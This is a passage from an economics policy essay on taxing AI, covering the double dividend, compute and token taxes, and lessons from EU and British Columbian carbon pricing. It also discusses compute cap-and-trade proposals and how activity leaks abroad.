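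Bovenberg and de Mooij (1994) showed in *Environmental Levies and Distortionary Taxation* that raising an existing pollution tax to pay for a lower labour tax reduces employment if people work less when real wages fall. In that case, the best pollution tax is below the marginal external cost. In *Environmental taxes and labor-market distortions* (1994), they studied polluting inputs, such as the energy that firms use, and found that the case for an environmental tax weakens as existing taxes do more damage, contrary to what advocates had assumed.

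Goulder allows that the strong form can hold if the tax system already has some other flaw and the new tax corrects enough of it. AI may be such a case. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, whom Albrecht cites, notes that an American company with 1,000 workers pays more tax than one with the same revenue and 1,000 machines. Rebelo and colleagues estimate that the effective tax on robots was just 1.8% after the 2017 tax reform. If machines are taxed that lightly, a modest AI tax that funded lower payroll taxes might make the economy more efficient even if automation did not harm outsiders.

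Many economists would reply that a low tax on machines is not a flaw, because taxing the ordinary return on investment discourages saving. Legislators who consider it a flaw could make the deductions for equipment less generous instead of creating a new tax.

Patel and Gordon warn that a tax can destroy its own base, and that warning applies here too. In the ten-firm example, an official who ignored the firms' response would expect revenue of 0.209 per task, almost twice what the tax raises. A higher rate would hardly help, since revenue peaks at a tax of about 0.33 and then falls. If retraining worked perfectly, both the tax and the revenue would disappear, and any payroll tax cut would need another source of funds.

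### If wages become a small part of the economy

The double dividend matters mainly because governments depend so heavily on taxing work. Korinek and Lockwood ask what happens if AI undermines that tax base. If m is labour's share of output, and ε is the percentage by which people cut their work when take-home pay falls by 1%, a labour tax can raise at most m/(1 + εm) of output. When ε is one half and labour receives two thirds of output, roughly as it does today, the maximum is 50% of output. If labour receives a tenth, the maximum is less than 10%. All American taxes together now raise about 25% of GDP, and at the same ε a labour tax alone could not match that once labour's share fell below about 29%.

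The effect on the double dividend probably changes as wages shrink. At first, a government that needed the same revenue would have to tax the remaining wages more heavily, which would do more damage. By Bovenberg and de Mooij's reasoning, this would make it more important to spend corrective revenue on cutting labour taxes, but would also increase the economic damage from the corrective tax. Once wages mattered little, there would be little work left for taxes to discourage, so the best corrective tax would move back towards the full marginal external cost, unless the taxes that had replaced labour taxes caused similar problems. Korinek and Lockwood do not analyse corrective taxes, so this extends their argument.

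Korinek and Lockwood would first tax consumption to raise revenue. A constant consumption tax applies to all spending, whether from wages or wealth, without penalizing saving. A token tax can serve the same purpose if it falls on households and exempts businesses, but the one in Casar's bill also taxes the AI that businesses buy. Taxes on compute and robots are taxes on capital, which Korinek and Lockwood would mostly save for a later stage, when AI systems might own most of the capital and reinvest what they earn. In their simplest model, the best tax rate on that capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4% a year, and doesn't depend on any harm AI causes.

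### The case against taxing an input

Albrecht bases his main objection to a compute tax on a theorem by the economists Diamond and Mirrlees, which holds that a government should raise revenue by taxing the final goods people buy and not the inputs to production. Compute is an input to activities such as drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection. Taxing it pushes firms towards costlier methods, so the economy produces less before the government has redistributed anything. The theorem assumes that the government has enough other taxes. The robot tax of Guerreiro and colleagues is an exception because the government in their model cannot tax the two kinds of worker separately.

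This is a strong objection to a compute tax that only raises money, but a much weaker one to a corrective tax. Coal is also an input, but that isn't an argument against a carbon tax.

Two possible benefits to outsiders could justify the subsidy that Albrecht raises as an alternative. The industry learns to make cheaper chips by making chips, and businesses build on AI in ways that its developers neither foresee nor profit from. He is not fully convinced, since the chipmaker Nvidia may capture most of the gains from its own learning. He also distrusts arguments from externalities in general, because people can too easily assert that AI is wonderful or deadly.

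He adds that compute is too narrow a base to raise much revenue, and quotes Korinek, who expects only "a little bit of money" from taxing it. The economic damage from a tax grows roughly with the square of its rate, so tripling the rate causes about nine times the damage.

The blogger McCluskey concedes the inefficiency in a July 2026 reply on Bayesian Investor, but he would still use a temporary compute tax if AI replaced so many workers so quickly that tax receipts collapsed just as welfare spending soared. He would first introduce a 30% value-added tax, a 2% tax on land values and a 35% corporate tax, rates he considers about as high as black markets, bank solvency and evasion allow. He estimates that these would still leave a trillion-dollar gap, and the compute tax would help prevent a debt crisis. Data centres take years to move, so he expects a short-lived tax to collect money before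 many of them leave.

Korinek and Lockwood's calculations give this some support. Raising all current American tax revenue from consumption would take a rate of about 37.5%, which is above McCluskey's ceiling. Compute would also be a much larger tax base in an economy that had replaced most of its workers. But McCluskey expects the world to be far richer within a few years of the shock, and lenders who agreed with him would have good reason to cover the gap. He also wants legislators to prepare a bill in advance, but investors who took it seriously would build fewer data centres, or build them abroad, before the emergency came.

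## What the European and British Columbian carbon prices show about AI

Opponents of carbon pricing also warned that investment would go abroad, and there is now enough experience to check whether they were right. The European Union and British Columbia are useful to compare because the EU capped emissions and let the market set the price, while British Columbia set the price and let emissions adjust.

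### The European Union's carbon market

The EU Emissions Trading System started in 2005. It covers about 10,000 power stations and factories and some flights, which together produce around 40% of EU emissions. Companies must hand over one permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Governments set the first caps without verified data on what each plant emitted, and issued too many permits. The price passed €30 in early 2006, then fell almost to zero by mid-2007, after the first verified figures revealed the surplus.

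The 2008 recession cut emissions and created another surplus. The American environmental group EDF (2015) put the surplus in January 2013 at 2.1 billion permits, about as many as the covered plants needed for all of 2005. The permit price stayed below €10 from 2012 until early 2018.

The EU then tightened the system. The cap fell by 1.7% a year until 2020 and now falls by 4.3% a year, according to Dwyer's *Q&A: What the EU's carbon market review means for climate action* (2026). Since 2019, a market stability reserve has held permits back from auction when too many are in circulation. The price rose tenfold between 2017 and 2021. It averaged €74 in 2025, according to *EU carbon markets 2026* (2026) by ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator.

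Companies still get about 43% of permits free, to discourage them from moving to countries without a carbon price. The EU plans to replace these free permits with a border charge. Since 1 January 2026, importers of cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen have had to buy certificates for the carbon released in making these goods. The European Commission's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* explains that the certificate price follows the auction price of permits. Free permits were due to end by 2034, but in July 2026 the Commission proposed keeping some until 2038 and lowering the cap more slowly after 2030.

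Emissions from the covered plants fell by almost 50% between 2005 and 2024, according to Commission figures in Agence Europe's *ETS* (2025). The carbon price did not cause all of this fall. Power stations account for nearly three-quarters of the fall since 2008, according to Nguyen and Moscovici (2026), and subsidies for wind and solar power also helped cut their emissions. Industrial emissions fell by only 21%.

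*The effect of the EU Emission Trading Scheme on emissions* (Bogachev and Venmans, 2026) estimates the system's effect by comparing covered plants with plants in the same country that had similar emissions but were exempt because of their small capacity. The sample included about 2,000 plants in France, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. Relative to the exempt plants, the covered plants cut their emissions by 12% in 2008–2012, 18% in 2013–2020 and 41% in 2021–2023.

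The 41% estimate is imprecise. Its standard error implies a range of roughly 21% to 57%. It also seems too high for European industry as a whole. If industrial emissions are 21% below their 2008 level and the system cut them by 41%, they would have grown by about a third without it, which is hard to believe. Bogachev and Venmans nevertheless consider their results a lower bound, partly because governments have also taxed the exempt plants' energy since about 2015. They acknowledge funding from Carbon Cap Management, a firm that invests in carbon markets.

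Earlier studies found smaller effects. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) combined 80 evaluations of 21 carbon prices and estimated that the EU system cut emissions by 7.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.0% to 10.5%. Those evaluations mostly cover years when permits cost around $20, so a larger effect at recent prices is plausible.

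### British Columbia's tax

British Columbia introduced its carbon tax in July 2008 at C$10 a tonne, on fuels that produce about 70% of the province's emissions. The rate rose by C$5 a year to C$30 in 2012, stayed there until 2018, and then rose again. By 2025 the tax added about 17 cents to a litre of fuel, or roughly C$80 a tonne. The government at first returned all the revenue through tax cuts and credits.

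Pretis (2022), in *Does a Carbon Tax Reduce CO2 Emissions?*, compared British Columbia with the other nine Canadian provinces from 1990 to 2016. He estimated that the tax cut transport emissions by 19% in the long run when he compared changes before and after it, but by an average of only 5% when he used a weighted mix of other provinces as the comparison. He found no statistically significant fall in total emissions, though with one taxed province and few years of data, he could easily have missed a modest effect. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues estimate a fall of 5.4%, with an interval of 1.2% to 9.6%.

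The tax doesn't appear to have reduced employment much. *Do Carbon Taxes Kill Jobs*, by Azevedo and colleagues, compared employment changes in the province's industries with those in the rest of Canada. Pretis reports that they found gains in some industries and losses in others, but no effect on total employment. He also cites one study that found a rise in employment, though its comparison may be flawed, and another that found slightly higher unemployment among less-educated workers.

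British Columbia set its consumer carbon tax to zero on 1 April 2025, the day the federal government stopped requiring one. The B.C. government (2025) said the tax had become "too politically divisive". It kept a separate carbon price for large industrial emitters.

### Three lessons, tested on AI

An AI regulator should start with a unit it can measure. Carbon is easy to measure, but Europe still issued too many permits because it had not first collected emissions figures for each plant. The regulator should therefore require a few years of verified reports before it sets a cap. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026), chooses compute as the unit because cloud companies already meter it, though compute is an imperfect measure of harm.

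Tokens are harder to verify. A company can divide the same text into tokens in several valid ways, and some models produce hidden reasoning that the customer never sees. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes audits in three stages. The cloud company that runs the model would first check the developer's count against its own records. If that check failed, the developer would pay a standard rate based on average use of that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect how the model generates its output.

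Irwin and colleagues concede that the first two stages are unsolved research problems, so for now auditors would need the intrusive third stage. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own chips has no cloud provider to check it. Irwin and colleagues suggest a register of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware, which would take years to put in place. Casar's backstop of 3% of revenue is much easier to enforce when a company sells its AI services, but it would not cover a company that runs a model for itself.

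**A rule can adjust the price.** The EU's market stability reserve adjusts the supply of permits based on how many are unused, which officials can count. Without a new political decision, it cut the permits for auction in 2020 by nearly 35%, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2020)740* (2020). Casar's token tax has a similar rule, tied to unemployment.

A rule for catastrophic risk would need its own indicator, which is much harder to find. Suppose developers learned each year to train an equally capable model with half the compute. A cap meant to hold capability steady would have to fall by 50% a year, compared with 4.3% for Europe's carbon cap, and the regulator would need a reliable measure of capability to know how fast to lower the cap. A rule also lasts only as long as its political support. The Commission's July proposal would cut the rate at which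 the reserve withdraws surplus permits from 24% to 12%.

**Returning the revenue visibly**, the usual advice for keeping a tax popular, did not save British Columbia's carbon tax. By the end, the province was probably returning much less than it collected. Daily Hive's *B.C. government to abolish its carbon tax after 17 years* gives the 2025/26 budget for the household credit as C$1.03 billion. The government expected to lose C$1.99 billion that year by cancelling both the tax and the credit. If that figure is net of the savings from ending the credit, the credit would have returned only about a third of the revenue.

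So the province did not really test what full repayment would have done. But its decision to keep the industrial price suggests that it also matters whether people see the charge. Drivers saw the tax whenever they bought fuel, while few Europeans see the price of a permit. A second European carbon market, which is due to cover heating and road fuel from 2028, will show how much this matters. Governments have already agreed to release more permits if its price passes €45.

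This creates a problem for token taxes. Irwin and colleagues would exempt businesses and charge only final consumers, as Korinek and Lockwood recommend, to avoid taxing an input to production. Economists have good reasons to prefer that design, but it would put the tax on household bills, where British Columbia's carbon tax was most politically vulnerable. Casar's version charges AI companies, so voters would be less likely to notice it.

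### When a cap is safer than a price

Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) explains how to choose between a tax and a cap when the regulator is unsure what cuts will cost. A mistake about costs leads to the wrong quantity under a tax, which fixes the price, and to the wrong price under a cap, which fixes the quantity. The better choice depends on whether harm or cost changes faster as the quantity changes.

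Suppose firms can cut the first unit of an activity for $1, the second for $2, and so on. The regulator expects a cut of 40 units to be best, which it can achieve with either a tax of $40 per unit or a cap. Then every unit turns out to cost $20 more to cut than expected. Under the tax, firms cut only 20 units, while under the cap they still cut 40, but the last one costs $60.

If each unit does $40 of harm however many there are, the right cut is 20 units, which the tax achieves, while the cap wastes $200. If harm instead rises steeply, with each uncut unit making the next one $4 more harmful, the right cut is 36 units. The cap then cuts four units too many, which loses $40, and the tax cuts 16 too few, which loses $640.

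Let c be how fast the cost of cutting another unit rises, d how fast the harm from another unit rises, and σ² the variance of the regulator's error about costs. The expected advantage of a tax over a cap is then σ²(c − d)/2c², so a tax is better only when c is larger than d.

This generally favours a tax for carbon, because one year's emissions add little to the total in the atmosphere. Job losses probably also do harm gradually enough for a tax to work. But catastrophic risk may jump once a model passes some level of ability. A tax set slightly too low could then let a developer cross that level, while a well-placed cap would prevent it.

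The regulator still has to know where to set the cap. In Weitzman's basic model, misjudging the harm causes the same loss under a tax or a cap, because firms respond to their own costs and not to the harm. A cap set above the dangerous level offers no protection, even if officials enforce it precisely. A cap also leaves companies with an unpredictable price. European permits reached €90 in January 2026 and had fallen to €64 by March.

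### Permits for training and permits for running models

Christoph proposes a cap on the compute used for high-stakes training runs. Developers would buy permits at auction and could trade them. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier, so those with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits for the same computation. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need permits for half that amount with a multiplier of 0.5, and for twice that amount with a multiplier of 2. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the system.

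This is a better design than a flat compute tax, because a developer saves money by making its model safer. Jensen's work supports a similar discount for passing a safety audit. If the multipliers matched the real differences in risk, the cap would limit total risk and let total compute grow as developers became safer. But the evaluators would have to estimate each developer's risk per unit of compute, at least relative to other developers, and an underestimate would loosen the cap. If they gave every developer a multiplier of 0.5 when 1 was correct, the permits would allow twice the intended risk.

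Trading is a less obvious problem. It does no harm with carbon, because a tonne does the same damage whoever emits it. With AI, one developer could buy most of the permits and use them for one very large training run. Total compute would stay within the cap, but the most capable model might be far more dangerous than if several developers had shared the permits. Christoph presents trading as a way to direct scarce compute to its most valuable uses, but in a race the highest bidder may well be the developer closest to the dangerous threshold. The system would therefore also need to limit the compute used in each run.

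Christoph acknowledges that "compute is not harm", that developers might split their work to stay below the threshold, and that carbon markets took years to calibrate. He compares his multipliers to the rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier loans. He argues that an imperfect price is better than none, but in the first phase of Europe's carbon market, permits were so plentiful that their price fell to almost nothing. A similar surplus of AI permits would give developers little reason to pay for better safeguards.

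In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi propose permits only for running models for customers, because they fear that a cap on all AI computation would damage research. Each company would receive free permits for electricity. Its allocation would equal its computation multiplied by a benchmark for power use and by an "assistance factor" that the regulator could adjust. Companies that used less power than the benchmark could sell their spare permits.

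Since the allocation grows with output, the system may not cap the total. If companies doubled their computation while the benchmark tightened by 10%, they would receive 80% more permits. The EU also bases free permits on output and benchmarks, but it takes them from a fixed total.

Bornstein and Bedi prove that a company would use less computation under their system, but only by assuming that its allocation is fixed. Suppose that in their model a unit of computation costs $1, a permit costs $3, and the performance parameter, k, is 1. With a fixed allocation, the company would halve its computation. Under their own formula, however, a company exactly at the benchmark would receive a permit for every extra unit it used, so it would not cut its computation. One that used a fifth less power than the benchmark would receive more permits than it needed for each extra unit, so it would double its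 computation. Basing the allocation on a two-year average, as the EU does, would only delay these effects.

Companies would still have a reason to use less electricity per calculation, which is part of what Bornstein and Bedi want. But the proposal would do nothing about dangerous training runs, and it could increase total electricity use.

### When the activity moves abroad

Leakage is the share of a reduction in one jurisdiction that is offset by an increase elsewhere. The early European evidence shows little sign of it. Imperial College London's *EU climate policy* reports that the EU's emissions trading system led French manufacturers to cut emissions by 43 million tonnes between 2005 and 2012 without reducing their profits. Bogachev and Venmans note that most studies found higher sales at covered firms between 2005 and 2013. But this evidence is indirect, and it comes from years when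 permits were cheap and most were given away, so it does not show what happens when companies have to pay a high price for every unit.

Leakage could also do more damage with AI. Carbon leakage is measured in tonnes emitted, which already reflects dirtier factories abroad, so any leakage below 100% still leaves global emissions lower. Measuring AI leakage in compute would miss the added risk when work moves to less careful developers. Suppose a tax removes 100 units of risky work from one country, and 60 of them move to developers abroad who pose twice the risk per unit. Those 60 units add as much risk as 120 did at home, so total risk rises by the equivalent of 20 domestic units. At that ratio, the tax raises total risk once leakage passes 50%, but if developers abroad are equally careful, it reduces risk at any leakage below 100%.

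No one has measured leakage from an AI tax, but it could be close to 100% if chipmakers can sell everything they make, because the chips that developers in the taxing country stop buying would go to buyers elsewhere. Export controls could prevent this by blocking those sales.

In *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), the Washington technology think tank ITIF argues that an American compute tax would send investment abroad and do little to slow AI worldwide. It notes that companies are already looking at Brazil and Mexico as opposition to data centres grows in the United States, and that the United Arab Emirates wants to become a hub. These examples show that companies have alternatives, but not how many would leave at a given tax rate.

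Irwin and colleagues would avoid relocation by charging the token tax where customers use AI. A company serving a customer in Greece would pay the Greek tax whether its servers were in Greece, Texas or Abu Dhabi. This would work much like a border adjustment, a charge on imports that matches the tax paid by domestic producers. Taxing use would also let countries without AI companies collect revenue.

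A token tax based on the customer's location would have one advantage over Europe's border charge, which protects manufacturers from untaxed imports at home but does not help them compete abroad. Bogachev and Venmans point out that the EU exports about a fifth of its steel. The token tax would not apply to exports, so a company would gain nothing by moving its servers. It would still carry a diplomatic risk, because the United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed digital services, and most of the leading AI companies are American. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act together, since a large market is harder to punish.

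Customers are much less mobile than data centres, so this design protects tax revenue well. But it would do little about the risk from training abroad. A developer would pay nothing until it sold tokens, but a model can be dangerous before then, or if the developer only uses it internally. A disaster could also reach people in countries where the developer has no customers. The tax would discourage training only by making a successful model slightly less profitable. If a quarter of a developer's sales were in the taxing countries, a 2% tax would take 0.5% of its total revenue.

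Europe's border charge affects production abroad because the bill depends on how much carbon the foreign factory released. To do the same for AI, a government would have to charge imported services according to how safely the developer had trained the model. Inspectors would need access to foreign laboratories, and even then the charge would influence only developers who wanted to sell in that market.
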